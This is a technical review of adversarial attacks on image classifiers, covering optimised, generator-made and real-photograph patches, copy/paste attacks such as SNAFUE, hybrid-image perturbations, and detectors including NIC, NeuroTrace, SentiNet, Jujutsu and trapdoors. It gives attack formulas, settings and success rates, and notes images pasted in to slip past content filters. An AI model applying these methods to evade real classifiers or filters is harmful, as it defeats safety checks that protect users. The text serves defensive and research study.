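Because the patches are public, a defender can also train on them. Kumar and Agarwal trained simple detectors to tell clean ImageNet photographs from patched ones. The best detector was about 99% accurate when the training and test images carried the same patch, but the best average fell to about 77% when they trained on one patch and tested on the other nine. They warn that the higher figure can give a false sense of security. Ten patches from one optimisation procedure are a narrow sample of what attackers might make, so a detector trained on all ten could still miss a new one.

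Placing patches at random also makes the attack considerably weaker than it could be. Kimhi and colleagues moved patches across ImageNet photographs in steps of two pixels and recorded how a ResNet-50 classified each version. At full size, about 5% of the image, the "plate" patch changed the label on 39% of correctly classified images when placed at random. For 84% of the images, at least one position worked. With a patch of 10 by 10 pixels, or 0.2% of the image, that figure was still 69%. These results are untargeted, and almost any small square would change some labels if tried at thousands of positions, so the patch's content doesn't explain the whole effect.

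Such a search needs the classifier's output for every position. Kimhi and colleagues also tried placing the patch without using the classifier's output. They ran a separate segmentation network, which marks the pixels that belong to objects, and covered the part it was most confident about. With the full-size "plate" patch, this beat random placement by 3 to 7 percentage points on the five classifiers in their table, which is less than the average gain of 8 points they report. This method chooses the position without any optimisation, but the patch itself is still optimised.

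### Naturalistic patches

An optimised patch usually looks like a burst of clashing colours. Brown and colleagues tried to disguise theirs by limiting how far any pixel could differ from a starting picture, with the condition ‖*p* − *p*<sub>orig</sub>‖<sub>∞</sub> < ε, and by pulling the patch towards a tie-dye pattern during training. The disguised patches kept much of their effectiveness. The optimiser still set every pixel separately, within the limits imposed by the disguise.

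Doan, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *TnT Attacks! Universal Naturalistic Adversarial Patches Against Deep Neural Network Systems*, used an image generator to make their patches. The generator comes from a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network turns random numbers into images and another, the discriminator, is trained to tell those images from real ones. They trained the GAN on 945 photographs of flowers from Google Images. The trained generator *G* turns any list *z* of 128 numbers into a picture that resembles a flower.

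From then on, Doan and colleagues keep the generator fixed and search for a *z* whose flower fools the classifier. They draw a random *z*, generate the flower, cut away its background and paste it into the lower right corner of a batch of images. The loss is the cross-entropy for the target label minus a multiple of the cross-entropy for the true label. Its gradient runs back through the classifier, the pasted image and the generator to *z*, and each of the 128 numbers then moves by 0.01:

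$$z \leftarrow z - 0.01 \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_z L)$$

This is the sign step of PGD, applied to a generator's input instead of to pixels. The search takes up to 20 steps. If the flower fools enough of the batch, the method checks it on separate validation images. If not, the search starts again from a new random *z*.

Twenty steps can change each number by at most 0.2, while the random starting values have a standard deviation of 1. Each search moves a distance of at most 2.3, and two random starting points are typically about 16 apart. The search therefore ends near the flower it started from, which helps the patch keep its appearance, so success probably depends on trying many starting points as well as on following the gradient. The attack is still optimised, because a classifier's loss determines which flower the search produces.

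Doan and colleagues found these patches, which they call TnTs, using 100 photographs. Four of them then produced their target label on 94% to 95% of all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. One of these patches had a success rate between 92% and 97% at nine different positions. In a survey of 250 people, 90% judged the flower patches natural, compared with 12% for patches of Brown and colleagues' type. In another survey of 250 people, the figures were 97% for real flower photographs and 90% for the generated ones.

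To test whether any flower would work as an adversarial patch, Doan and colleagues pasted 256 randomly chosen real flowers into test images, covering about a fifth of each image. The share of 1,000 ImageNet photographs given a wrong label rose from 21.1% to 30.5%. The error rate varied so little between flowers that choosing the most effective one would hardly have helped. Hiding part of the image therefore can't explain the TnTs' success. The test is weaker evidence about using photographs in general as patches, since flowers are unrelated to most target labels.

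Patches need more area to look natural. The TnTs cover 10% to 20% of the image, two to four times as much as an ImageNet-Patch patch. When Doan and colleagues also let the generator's weights change, patches covering only 2% of the image reached 100% success on 100 images, but they no longer looked like flowers. Transfer between networks is also uneven. Counting any wrong label as an error, patches made on WideResNet50 caused errors on other networks more than 60% of the time, while one made on the less accurate SqueezeNet caused errors on WideResNet50 36% of the time, not far above the rate with random flowers.

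More recent work replaces the GAN with a diffusion model, which generates an image by removing noise step by step. The model often works on a compressed "latent" form of the image, which a decoder then turns into pixels. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) describes several such patches for attacking object detectors, which locate objects in a scene. *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations* (2026) applies the method to face matching. In its attack, a trained generator adds an offset to the latent form of an ordinary picture, and the frozen diffusion model decodes the sum into a patch.

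### Context-aware patches

Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, start from an existing piece of image, the seed patch δ, and train a network *G* to redraw it. Their loss has three parts:

$$-\log P(\hat{y} \mid x \oplus G(\delta)) \;+\; \lambda_1 \|G(\delta) - \delta\|_2 \;+\; \lambda_2 \|\phi(G(\delta)) - \phi(\delta)\|_2$$

The symbol ⊕ means pasting the patch into the image. The first term rewards the target label. The λ₁ term keeps the patch's pixels close to the seed's, and the λ₂ term keeps its features φ, extracted by a fixed VGG16 network, close to the seed's, so that the redrawn patch keeps the seed's general look. The attack runs Grad-CAM on a surrogate ResNet-50 to map which regions of the image matter most for a given label, then places the patch at the map's peak.

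The reported attack success rate depended heavily on the patch's position. With a patch of 32 by 32 pixels, about 2% of the image, the rate on ResNet-50 was 97.8% at the Grad-CAM peak and about 5% at random positions or in the centre. On the transformer ViT-B/32, however, the rate was 98.0% in the centre and 33.4% at the Grad-CAM peak.

Kazoom and colleagues describe their method as a conditional GAN, but its loss has no discriminator. They call the attack black-box because the Grad-CAM map comes from a surrogate, but they train *G* by gradient descent on a loss that, by their account, includes the victim's score for the target label. This requires either the victim's weights or a way to estimate the gradient from queries, and they describe no such estimate. In the published algorithm, *G* receives the seed patch but not the scene, so only the patch's placement adapts to its context. The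 reported success rates also differ for what appears to be the same transformer and patch size, with random placement reaching 87.9% in the main results and 97.9% in a later comparison of loss terms. The near-perfect figures should be independently confirmed before anyone treats them as a benchmark.

For all their differences in appearance, these patches depend on a classifier's gradients. A real-image patch, cut from an existing photograph, does without them.

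| Patch | What the attacker optimises | Access to a model | Universal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise-like (Brown and colleagues, Pintor and colleagues) | Every pixel value in the patch | Gradients of the target or of surrogates | Yes, through averaging over images |
| Naturalistic, from a fixed generator (Doan and colleagues) | The generator's input *z* | Gradients of the target or of a surrogate, plus the generator | Yes, after a check on unseen images |
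| Naturalistic, from a seed patch (Kazoom and colleagues) | The weights of the network that redraws the seed | Gradients of a classifier, plus a surrogate for the position | The content can be, but the position changes with each image |
| Real-image | Nothing, though the attacker may select among candidates | None to make the patch; labels or scores for selection | Not by design |

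## Attacks built from real images without optimisation

An attacker makes a real-image patch by cutting a piece out of one photograph and pasting it into another. If this changes the classifier's label, it is a copy/paste attack. The attacker may resize the piece but never adjusts its pixels in response to a model's output. The difficulty is choosing which photograph to paste, and researchers have mostly looked for hints in optimised patches.

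### Finding copy/paste attacks by hand

Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, studied which visual features a ResNet-50 associated with which labels. They first optimised patches through an image generator so that the patches contained recognisable shapes, roughly as Doan and colleagues later did with flowers. One patch that made the network label bees as flies contained coloured circles. Traffic lights also have coloured circles, so the researchers pasted a photograph of one into a picture of a bee. The network's label changed from "bee", with a score of 55%, to "fly", with a score of 97%. They credit this method, called a copy/paste attack, to three earlier works.

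A photograph of a traffic light can test whether the coloured circles in an optimised patch cause its effect. The patch might instead work through a fine pattern that people can't see. The photograph hasn't been optimised, so if it has the same effect, the circles are probably responsible.

This method depends on a person spotting the motif and thinking of an object that has it. For nearly all their attacks, Casper and colleagues tried at most ten photographs. They then displayed the six of 50 source images on which the pasted photograph had raised the target's score most. Their examples therefore show that copy/paste attacks exist, but not how often they succeed.

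A baseline from the same work suggests that an attacker is unlikely to succeed by luck alone. When photographs of the target class were used as patches limited to 1/16 of the image, the target class received an average score of only 0.0024. Still, Casper and colleagues mention that, in practice, people have inserted small images into pornographic pictures to get them past content filters.

### SNAFUE

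Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, removed the person from the search. Their method is SNAFUE, short for Search for Natural Adversarial Features Using Embeddings. It requires a source class, a target class, a large pool of photographs and full access to the classifier, which was a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. For each pair of classes, it works as follows:

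1. Optimise 30 synthetic patches that push images of the source class towards the target label, and keep the ten best.
2. Run these ten patches and all the photographs through the classifier, and record the activations in the layer just before the logits. This list of numbers is the image's embedding. The logits are weighted sums of these numbers, so two images with similar embeddings get similar logits.
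3. Compare the embedding *u* of each photograph with the embedding *v* of each patch by their cosine similarity, *u*·*v* / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖). Activations in this layer are never negative, so the result runs from 0 (no active features in common) to 1 (the same features in the same proportions).
4. Discard the photographs for which the classifier already ranks the target among its ten likeliest labels, and keep the 300 closest of the rest.
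5. Paste each of the 300 at random positions into 50 images of the source class, and keep the ten that raise the target's score most.

To favour what the synthetic patches have in common, SNAFUE gives less weight to features that vary a lot between them before the comparison in step 3. The weight is one minus the ratio of the feature's standard deviation to its mean, or zero if that would be negative. A feature that averages 2 across the ten patches with a standard deviation of 0.5 gets a weight of 0.75, and one with the same mean and a standard deviation of 3 gets a weight of zero. SNAFUE also multiplies each patch's embedding by a measure of the patch's success. But cosine similarity ignores the length of a vector, so by the published formula this scaling only eliminates the least successful patch.

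The embeddings greatly reduce the number of classifications needed. Casper and colleagues give the size of the pool as 265,457 images, though the parts they list add up to 245,457. Pasting every one into 50 source images would take about 13 million classifications for each pair of classes. SNAFUE needs 15,000, plus a single pass through the pool that serves all pairs. Most of the running time goes into optimising the synthetic patches. Using four of these patches worked about as well as using 64, but screening more photographs in step 5 raised the success rate.

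### How often the photographs worked

Casper and colleagues define a patch's success rate as the share of source images that get the target label with the patch, minus the share that get it without. They first attacked similar classes, using each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes as a source and the five classes that the network most confused it with as targets. Ten photographs for each of the 5,000 pairs gave them 50,000 natural patches. They then attacked dissimilar classes, using ten items of clothing as sources and ten traffic-related objects, such as fire engines and street signs, as targets.

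| Patches | Number | Success rate of at least 50% |
|---|---|---|
| SNAFUE, similar classes | 50,000 | 3,451 (6.9%) |
| SNAFUE, similar classes, best patch for each pair | 5,000 | 963 (19.3%) |
| Control, similar classes: crops from photographs of the target class | Not given | 10.4% |
| SNAFUE, clothing to traffic objects | 1,000 | 1 (0.1%) |

(The published percentage for the second row is 19.5%, but 963 out of 5,000 is 19.3%.)

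Many of the successful patches are easy to describe. Pictures of cats made the network label envelopes as cartons, presumably because cats in the training photographs often sat in cartons. Pictures of young children made it label a "bicycle-built-for-two" as a tricycle. Other associations are harder to explain, such as the one between red or orange cars and fiddler crabs.

The control result weakens the case for SNAFUE as a method of attack. Crops from the centre of target-class photographs, screened in the same proportion, succeeded more often than SNAFUE's choices and required no synthetic patches. SNAFUE is handicapped by step 4, which discards photographs that look like the target to the classifier. This filter is useful for finding surprising mistakes in a network, but someone who only wants attack images to test a detector has less reason to exclude the obvious candidates. However,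 an envelope with a carton pasted on it does contain a carton, so "carton" is hardly a clear error. The filter doesn't completely solve this problem. In an attack that made hippopotamuses look like Indian elephants to the network, the photographs that passed the filter showed African elephants.

The patches were also large. Casper and colleagues enlarged each photograph to 100 by 100 pixels and pasted it into a 256 by 256 image, so it covered about 15% of the area, compared with 6% in the 2021 baseline. The larger area, the similar classes and the screening probably all help explain why target-class crops were useful here but almost useless before. The published rates may be slightly too high. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so the photographs used to screen the patches appear to be the same ones used to measure their success.

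Between dissimilar classes, real photographs used as patches were far weaker than optimised patches, which usually fooled the network on more than half of the source images. Still, 54% of these natural patches worked on at least one source image, and 87 of the 100 class pairs had such a patch. One success in 50 is poor for a universal patch, but it may be enough for an attacker who can choose which image to alter.

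These numbers are old. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) applied SNAFUE to a ResNet-50 in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, but for a different purpose, and the paper's copy/paste rates are still those of the old ResNet-18. They trained 12 faults into the ResNet-50, such as answering "cicada" whenever a fork was in the picture, and tested whether people could identify the cause from the images that each of nine tools produced. SNAFUE was one of the best tools, though none of them helped people pick the right answer out of eight more than half of the time.

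Nobody seems to have published a repeat of this work on classifiers from 2025 or 2026. The nearest recent result comes from a test using pictures with the name of a wrong object written on them. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) reports that CLIP, a 2021 OpenAI model that matches images with descriptions, chose the written name 50.5% of the time. Words are a rather special kind of image content for a model trained on captions, so this result is weak evidence about photographs of cats and traffic lights.

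### Spreading a second image over the first

A second image can also cover the whole of the first. The simplest way is to blend them:

$$x' = (1-\alpha)\,x + \alpha z$$

Here *z* is the second image and α is its share of the blend. With α = 0.1, a pixel value of 100 in *x* and 200 in *z* becomes 110. A linear model's scores for the blend are the same mixture of its scores for the two images. Suppose the true label leads by 5 in *x* and trails by 5 in *z*. Its lead in the blend is 5 − 10α, so the label changes only when α passes 0.5, the point at which both images are equally visible. To guarantee staying within a perturbation budget of 8/255, the attacker must keep α to about 0.03, which reduces the lead only from 5 to 4.7. Real networks are not linear and may change the label earlier, but plain blending is clearly an inefficient way to use a small budget.

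The attacker can also use the second image, *z*, as the perturbation. They rescale *z* so that black becomes −1 and white becomes 1, multiply it by ε and add it to *x*. This changes *x* by the full ε only where *z* is black or white, and hardly at all where *z* is mid-grey.

The third option is to swap frequency bands between images. Blurring an image leaves its low frequencies, mostly broad areas of light and colour. Subtracting the blurred version from the original leaves the high frequencies, the edges and textures. Combining the low frequencies of one picture with the high frequencies of another gives a hybrid image, an older visual trick in which people see one picture close up and the other from a distance.

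### Hybrid Image Transformation

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks with Training-free Hybrid Image Transformation*, turned this trick into an attack. (They are a different team from the Zhang and colleagues who attacked commercial vision-language models.) By "no-box" they mean that the attacker has no access to the target, a surrogate or the training data. Their formula is

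$$x' = \mathrm{clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big(x * G + \lambda\,(p - p * G)\big)$$

Here ∗ *G* is a blur, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the 17 by 17 pixels around it. The first term is the low-frequency part of the photograph *x*, and the bracket is the high-frequency part of a pattern *p*. The factor λ, which they set to 1, balances the two. The clip enforces the perturbation budget, as the projection in PGD does. For example, if a pixel is 100 in the photograph and 110 after blurring, and the same pixel is 200 in the pattern and 130 after blurring, the sum is 110 + (200 − 130) = 180. If ε is 16 on the scale from 0 to 255, the clip reduces this to 100 + 16 = 116.

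Zhang and colleagues used a plotting program to draw sets of concentric circles, squares and rhombuses, then shrank them and tiled them across the image. The circles worked best. The attack needs no optimisation because it follows a fixed rule, but the only real image it uses is the one being attacked.

The fixed-pattern attack was tested on 10,000 ImageNet photographs that ten undefended networks had all classified correctly. It made the networks give a wrong label on 98.13% of the images on average with ε = 25.5, and on 88.67% with ε = 16. At ε = 16, the best transfer attack in the comparison, an iterated gradient-sign attack built on a ResNet-152, averaged 88.84% on the other nine networks. The fixed pattern nearly matched this without using a gradient, though ε = 16 is twice the common limit of 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale.

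Random noise does much worse. Zhang and colleagues compared noise that was random at every pixel with noise that kept one random sign along a whole row, and the striped noise fooled the networks more often in every case. Repeating the pattern and drawing its lines closer together also helped, up to a point. ResNet-152 labelled 76% of the images it got wrong as "shower curtain", and ImageNet's shower curtains often have repeating circles, so the pattern seems to be partly aligned with a class that the networks have already learned.

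Real photographs made poor patterns. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the circles with four randomly selected ImageNet pictures, at ε = 16, the average success rate was 25.7% with a robin, 33.1% with a terrier, 36.6% with a mushroom and 39.0% with an ear of grain. The more textured pictures did better, probably because smooth areas, such as an out-of-focus background, have almost no high-frequency content, so the formula only blurs *x* there. This blur alone may cause some of the errors. The blur contributes little with the circles, because adding the circle pattern to the unblurred photograph still succeeded on 84.7% of the images.

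### Photographs that need no editing

At one edge of the category, the attacker changes nothing. *Boosting Imperceptibility of Stable Diffusion-based Adversarial Examples Generation with Momentum* (2024) defines natural adversarial examples as the set

$$A = \{x \in S \mid O(x) \neq F(x)\}$$

where *S* contains all realistic, naturally occurring images, *O*(*x*) is the true label and *F*(*x*) the classifier's. Under this definition, every ordinary mistake on a photograph counts. What makes such images adversarial in practice is that somebody has gone looking for them.

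Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, built ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 unmodified photographs from 200 ImageNet classes. For the dragonfly class, they downloaded 81,413 pictures from a website where people post wildlife sightings and ran ten crops of each through two versions of ResNet-50. They deleted a picture if either network classified any crop correctly or gave the correct label a score above 15%, which left 8,925. To keep the errors varied, they then limited how often any one confusion could occur, which left 1,452. From these they picked 80 clear pictures by hand, about one in a thousand of the downloads, and could have picked hundreds more.

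The selected pictures also fooled networks that were not used to select them. A DenseNet-121 classified about 2% of ImageNet-A correctly, compared with roughly 90% of ordinary ImageNet pictures from the same classes. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that people classify about 90% of ImageNet-A correctly. The networks date from 2019 or earlier, and the comparisons already suggested that better architectures would help, so the 2% figure does not indicate how current classifiers would perform.

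After looking at tens of thousands of candidate images, Hendrycks and colleagues found that networks often took a label from the surroundings, such as "hummingbird" from a hummingbird feeder or "shovel" from snow. A copy/paste attack exploits the same weakness by adding a misleading object to the scene, which gives the attacker more control. ImageNet-A provides pictures that networks get wrong, but it isn't useful to an attacker who must disguise one particular object.

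### Where selection ends and optimisation begins

Some attacks start from a real photograph and refine it by querying the classifier. The attacker submits a photograph of the target class, mixes in a little of the source image, and keeps the change if the label stays the same. After many rounds, the picture looks like the source image but still has the target's label. This needs no gradients or scores, but it is still an optimised attack, because each new version depends on the classifier's response to the last. The redrawn seed patches of Kazoom and colleagues also count as optimised.

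Selection works differently. The attacker has a set *C* of finished candidates, obtains the model's score *s* for each, and keeps the best:

$$\hat{z} = \arg\max_{z \in C} s(z)$$

Finding such an image may take thousands of classifier outputs, as it did for ImageNet-A, but the attacker uses them only to choose a photograph. The attacker does not change the photograph's pixels, so it contains no adjustment for a detector to find.

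Selection is also much weaker than optimisation if the candidates have no meaningful content. In the linear example used earlier, the best of a million random patterns would shift the score by only about 0.07, compared with 5.9 for an optimised one. Photographs are better candidates because some already contain features that raise the classifier's score for another class.

SNAFUE combines selection with optimisation. Its last step is to select a photograph, which is resized but otherwise unaltered before being pasted. But the shortlist comes from optimised patches and the classifier's internal activations, so the attacker needs the weights. The crops in the control experiment required only scores. Kimhi and colleagues chose where to put a patch by trying thousands of positions, which is also selection if the attacker lists the positions in advance.

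A fixed rule can still involve selection, because someone has to choose its settings. Zhang and colleagues chose circles, a spacing and a tile size after comparing success rates on the same ten networks for which they reported results. Their experiment on networks that distinguish bird species or models of cars and aircraft is a fairer test, because they kept the default settings. With a budget of ε = 10, the average success rate there was 38.9%.

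For six defended networks, they changed the tile size to whatever worked best on those networks. With larger tiles and ε = 16, the attack fooled three adversarially trained networks on 48% to 62% of the images, while a seven-by-seven grid of smaller rhombuses succeeded on only 6.6%. Against three networks with built-in denoising, even the best setting produced error rates of only 14% to 21%, compared with 9% to 15% on clean images. They had reason to try larger tiles, because earlier research had suggested that coarser patterns would work better against defences. But they chose the final setting using the defended networks' outputs, so the attacks were not strictly designed without knowledge of the defence, even though they used no optimisation.

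## How detectors use features that stay the same

A detector measures a property of an image and uses the result to decide whether to accept the image. This works best if the measurement hardly varies among images of the same kind. Researchers call such a measurement invariant, but they use the word in three ways. It can mean a regularity of clean images, whose absence makes an image suspicious, or a property that attacks share, whose presence does. It can also have its mathematical meaning, a quantity that keeps its value under a transformation such as rotating the image.

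Every detector also assumes something about how an attack was made or what it does. For example, it might assume that a search over pixels leaves noise behind, or that a patch changes the label of any picture it is pasted into. The difference matters here because an attack made without optimisation can have the same effect as an optimised one.

The assumption is not always explicit. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021), a survey, divides detectors into supervised ones, which learn from clean and attacked images, and unsupervised ones, which learn from clean images alone. A supervised detector's assumption comes partly from its training set. If every attacked image in that set came from a gradient method, the detector may learn the marks of gradient methods, whatever its designers intended.

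### Regularities of clean inputs

The best-known detector of this type is NIC, short for neural-network invariant checking (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2019). It monitors the classifier's internal layers while the classifier processes an image. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, called its activations. Ma and colleagues argue that attacks exploit these layers in two main ways. In some attacks, small changes to one layer's activations switch on a substantially different set of neurons in the next layer. In others, the usual neurons are active, but their values are far from normal.

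NIC checks two kinds of invariant. A value invariant describes the activations that clean images produce in a single layer. A provenance invariant describes how the active neurons in one layer lead to those in the next. Both are learned probability distributions, so a clean image can occasionally violate them.

To learn a value invariant, the defender runs many clean images through the classifier, records one layer's activations, and fits a one-class model to them. Unlike an ordinary classifier, which learns a boundary between two groups, this model is trained on one group and learns a boundary around it. Anything outside the boundary is an outlier.

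Provenance invariants need an extra step because the raw activations of two large layers are unwieldy to compare. NIC attaches a small classifier to each layer and trains it to predict the image's label from that layer's activations, while the original classifier's weights stay fixed. A one-class model then learns which pairs of predictions from neighbouring layers are normal. For example, the small classifier on one layer might predict "deer" with a score of 0.8 and the one on the next layer "horse" with 0.9. If such jumps are rare among clean images, the one-class model treats the pair as abnormal, even if each layer's activations look normal separately.

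NIC runs every model on each new image and combines their results into a joint decision. Rejecting an image whenever any single model rejects it would be too strict, because 20 independent models that each reject 1% of clean images would together reject about 18% of them.

Ma and colleagues tested NIC on 13 classifiers and 11 attacks. Seven of the attacks were gradient-based, including the fast gradient sign method and three versions of the Carlini-Wagner attack. The other four changed the image's content, for instance by brightening every pixel equally or adding small black rectangles that resemble dirt on a lens. Detection accuracy was above 90% for all 11. The false positive rate was below 4% in most cases but rose to "less than 15%" on ImageNet, which could mean rejecting one clean photograph in seven. A varied collection of photographs produces varied activations, which are harder to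 enclose in a tight boundary.

NIC learns only from clean images, so it makes no direct assumption about how an attack was made. It assumes that an attack which changes the label must also produce unusual activations somewhere in the network. The tests included brightness changes and dirt, which gives some evidence that this assumption holds beyond noise-like perturbations. Ma and colleagues also designed an attack with full knowledge of NIC. On MNIST, this attack needed perturbations 1.4 times as large as before and took 1,200 times as long to construct, so NIC made attacks harder but did not rule them out.

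### NeuroTrace

*NeuroTrace* (Ben Hmida, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea with a more detailed record of what happens inside the network. For each image, the software builds a graph whose nodes stand for channels in convolutional layers and neurons in fully connected layers. A channel is the grid of activations from a single filter. Each node stores the mean of its activations, their overall size and the share that are zero or close to it. The software drops nodes whose activations are below a threshold. Edges link each node to those it feeds into and carry the network's weights.

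A second neural network, designed for graphs, then classifies the result. Each of its three layers updates every node's description using the average of its neighbours' descriptions, so information spreads three steps through the graph. The network then averages over all nodes and returns a probability that the image was attacked.

Unlike NIC, this detector is supervised. For each of six attacks on a CIFAR-10 classifier, Ben Hmida and colleagues trained it on 800 clean and 800 attacked images and tested it on 200 of each. Accuracy ranged from 96.75% for the fast gradient sign method to 99% for an attack that transforms parts of the image to improve transfer between models. With the threshold set for a 1% false positive rate, the detector caught 89% to 99% of the attacked images.

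However, the perturbation budget was up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 77/255, which is nearly ten times the usual 8/255. Larger perturbations are usually easier to detect, so high accuracy at this budget is weak evidence about performance at 8/255, although Ben Hmida and colleagues call it a stress test.

The researchers also trained the detector on attacks that use the classifier's gradients and tested it on attacks that do not, then did the reverse. Accuracy ranged from 96.67% to 100%. These figures are consistent with a test set of only 30 clean and 30 attacked images, in which one mistake lowers accuracy by 1.67 percentage points. All six attacks search for a perturbation, so the experiment provides little evidence about images made without a search.

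NeuroTrace did better than CIGA, an earlier graph-based detector, on all six attacks. On PGD, for example, it had a detection rate of 99.75%, compared with 90.09% for CIGA. But the comparison is uneven because NeuroTrace's training data included attacked images, whereas CIGA, like NIC, uses one-class models.

It is also unclear how much the graph itself contributes to detection. The average graph had 2,330 nodes under each of the three CIFAR-10 attacks for which Ben Hmida and colleagues give sizes, and the average number of edges differed by less than 0.2% between attacks. The useful information may lie mostly in the activation statistics attached to the nodes, but Ben Hmida and colleagues leave testing this to future work. They also give inconsistent figures for the time needed to build a graph for the CIFAR-10 classifier, 15 to 25 milliseconds in one place and 16 to 21 seconds in another.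 This thousandfold difference determines whether anyone could use the detector on live traffic.

### Influence that moves with the patch

SentiNet, from Chou and colleagues, cuts out the most influential region of an image and pastes it into other images, where a universal patch should still determine the label.

To find the region, it uses Grad-CAM, the mapping method that Kazoom and colleagues used to place their patches. Let *A<sup>k</sup>* be the *k*-th channel in one of the network's last layers and *y<sup>c</sup>* the logit for class *c*. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of *y<sup>c</sup>* over all *Z* positions in the channel, which gives the channel's weight, and then adds up the weighted channels:

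$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

If two channels have weights 0.5 and −0.2, a position where their activations are 4 and 1 gets a value of 1.8. A position with activations 0 and 3 gets −0.6, which is set to zero. The result is a coarse map of the places that support the label.

SentiNet then proceeds as follows:

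1. Split the image into segments, classify each one, and keep the two most confident labels other than the image's own. These are guesses at what else is in the picture.
2. Compute the Grad-CAM map for the image's label and keep every position with at least 15% of the highest value. Make further masks by removing the areas that also support one of the other labels, so that a patch is separated from, say, the face next to it.
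3. Paste the masked region into 100 clean test images and count how many take on the suspicious image's label.
4. Fill the same region with random noise, paste that into the test images, and record the classifier's average confidence.

Step 4 controls for the region's size. A large region may change many labels simply by covering the objects, in which case noise of the same shape will also lower the classifier's confidence. If the region changes 90 labels out of 100 but noise in its place leaves the classifier confident, the region's content must be causing the changes.

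SentiNet represents each image as a point with two coordinates, the number of labels changed and the confidence under noise. It needs only clean images for training. It fits a curve along the outer edge of their points and flags any image whose point lies too far beyond that curve.

Chou and colleagues pasted the "toaster" patch of Brown and colleagues into 400 ImageNet photographs, covering about a quarter of each. The patch fooled the VGG-16 classifier on 338 of them, and SentiNet detected 333 of these, or 98.5%, with a false positive rate of 4.8%. In a video of a banana beside a printed patch, SentiNet detected 93.7% of the attacked frames but also flagged 9.8% of the clean ones.

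*Jujutsu* (Chen, Dash and Pattabiraman, 2023), a later detector built on the same idea, measures influence with the gradient of the label's score with respect to the pixels. These gradients fluctuate a lot between nearly identical images, so the detector averages them over several copies of the image with random noise added. It then averages over neighbouring pixels, because a patch tends to be influential throughout and an ordinary object only in places. It marks a box around the highest point, covering about 20% of the image, as the suspicious region.

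Jujutsu moves the box into only two held-out images, placing it over the part of each that least influences that image's label. If the classifier then gives both images the suspicious image's label, Jujutsu raises an alarm. SentiNet leaves the region in its original position, where it may cover the main object in a test image.

The weakness of this rule is that real objects can also keep their labels when moved to another picture. Chen and colleagues show a photograph of a Chihuahua whose box contained the whole dog. After Jujutsu moved the box into a picture of a dowitcher, a wading bird, the classifier labelled the result "Chihuahua", so Jujutsu flagged the clean photograph as an attack. False positives were most common on ImageNet and a ten-class subset of it, at about 4% and 9%, because an object in these pictures may fit inside the box. They were below 1% for scenes, and there were none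 for faces, where the box holds only part of what the classifier needs.

A second stage reduces these errors. Jujutsu blanks out some of the pixels in the box, and an image generator fills the gaps from the surroundings. If the repaired image keeps its label, Jujutsu withdraws the alarm, on the assumption that damage to a patch would have broken its hold on the label. The share of pixels blanked out controls how cautious the system is. For patches covering 5% to 7% of an ImageNet photograph, the average results were:

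| Share of the box blanked out | Attacks still detected (%) | False positives (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 53.7 | 0.34 |
| 50% | 93.6 | 0.95 |
| 75% | 96.9 | 1.67 |
| 100% | 96.9 | 1.74 |

On the same ImageNet test, SentiNet detected 73.0% of the attacks, with 7.7% false positives. Chou and colleagues reported a much higher detection rate of 98.5%, but their patch was about four times as large, and Chen and colleagues attacked a different network, a ResNet-50.

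Both detectors assume that the attack sits in one small area (though SentiNet also handled two patches at once), that this area strongly influences the label, and that it would still do so if moved to another picture. These assumptions don't depend on how the pixels were produced. Jujutsu's weakest result fits the last assumption, because a less universal patch is less likely to change the label of another picture and is therefore harder to detect. On faces, the 7% patch had an attack success rate of 99% and a detection rate of 99%, while the 5% patch had an attack success rate of 83% and a detection rate of 69%.

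### Unusually large activations

Feature norm clipping uses a different consequence of a patch's dominance. At each position in a convolutional layer, the activations of all the channels form a vector *v*. The length of this vector, or norm, shows how strongly the network responds there. Many classifiers average these vectors over the whole image before computing the logits, so a patch that covers few positions can prevail by producing very long vectors at those positions. The defence shortens any vector longer than a limit τ:

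$$v \leftarrow v \cdot \min\!\Big(1,\ \frac{\tau}{\|v\|}\Big)$$

For example, a grid might have 49 positions, 48 with vectors of length 10 and one, at the patch, with a vector of length 300. If the ordinary vectors partly cancel because they point in different directions, the patch will probably determine the average. Clipping vectors to a maximum length of 20 means the patch counts for no more than two ordinary positions. Clipping also shortens strong responses to real objects, so a limit that is too low would reduce accuracy on clean images.

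Feature norm clipping isn't a detector in the strict sense, because it outputs a class label and doesn't report whether the image was attacked. It belongs here because it assumes that universal patches share a measurable effect on the network, which is to produce unusually large activations. The evidence for this effect comes from patches optimised to raise one class's score as far as possible. Clipping would not stop a patch that changes the label with ordinary-sized activations.

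### Trapdoors for the attacker's search

The detectors described so far look for regularities that attacks happen to have. In *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2019) instead create such a regularity themselves. Their defence is a kind of honeypot, which in security means a target made attractive in order to expose whoever attacks it.

The defender creates a trapdoor by picking a secret pattern, such as a faint arrangement of pixels, and training the classifier to return a certain label whenever the pattern is present. The classifier handles ordinary images as before. A gradient attack towards that label follows the steepest improvement in the loss, which tends to lead to the trapdoor because it is an easy way to produce the label. The finished attack image may not look like the secret pattern, but it produces activations inside the network similar to those the pattern produces.

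To detect this, the defender stores the average activations that the secret pattern produces. When the classifier gives an image the trapdoor's label, the detector measures the cosine similarity between the image's activations and the stored ones, and flags the image if the similarity exceeds a threshold. The defender uses clean images to set the threshold for an acceptable false positive rate. SNAFUE also uses cosine similarity, to compare the activations of photographs with those of synthetic patches.

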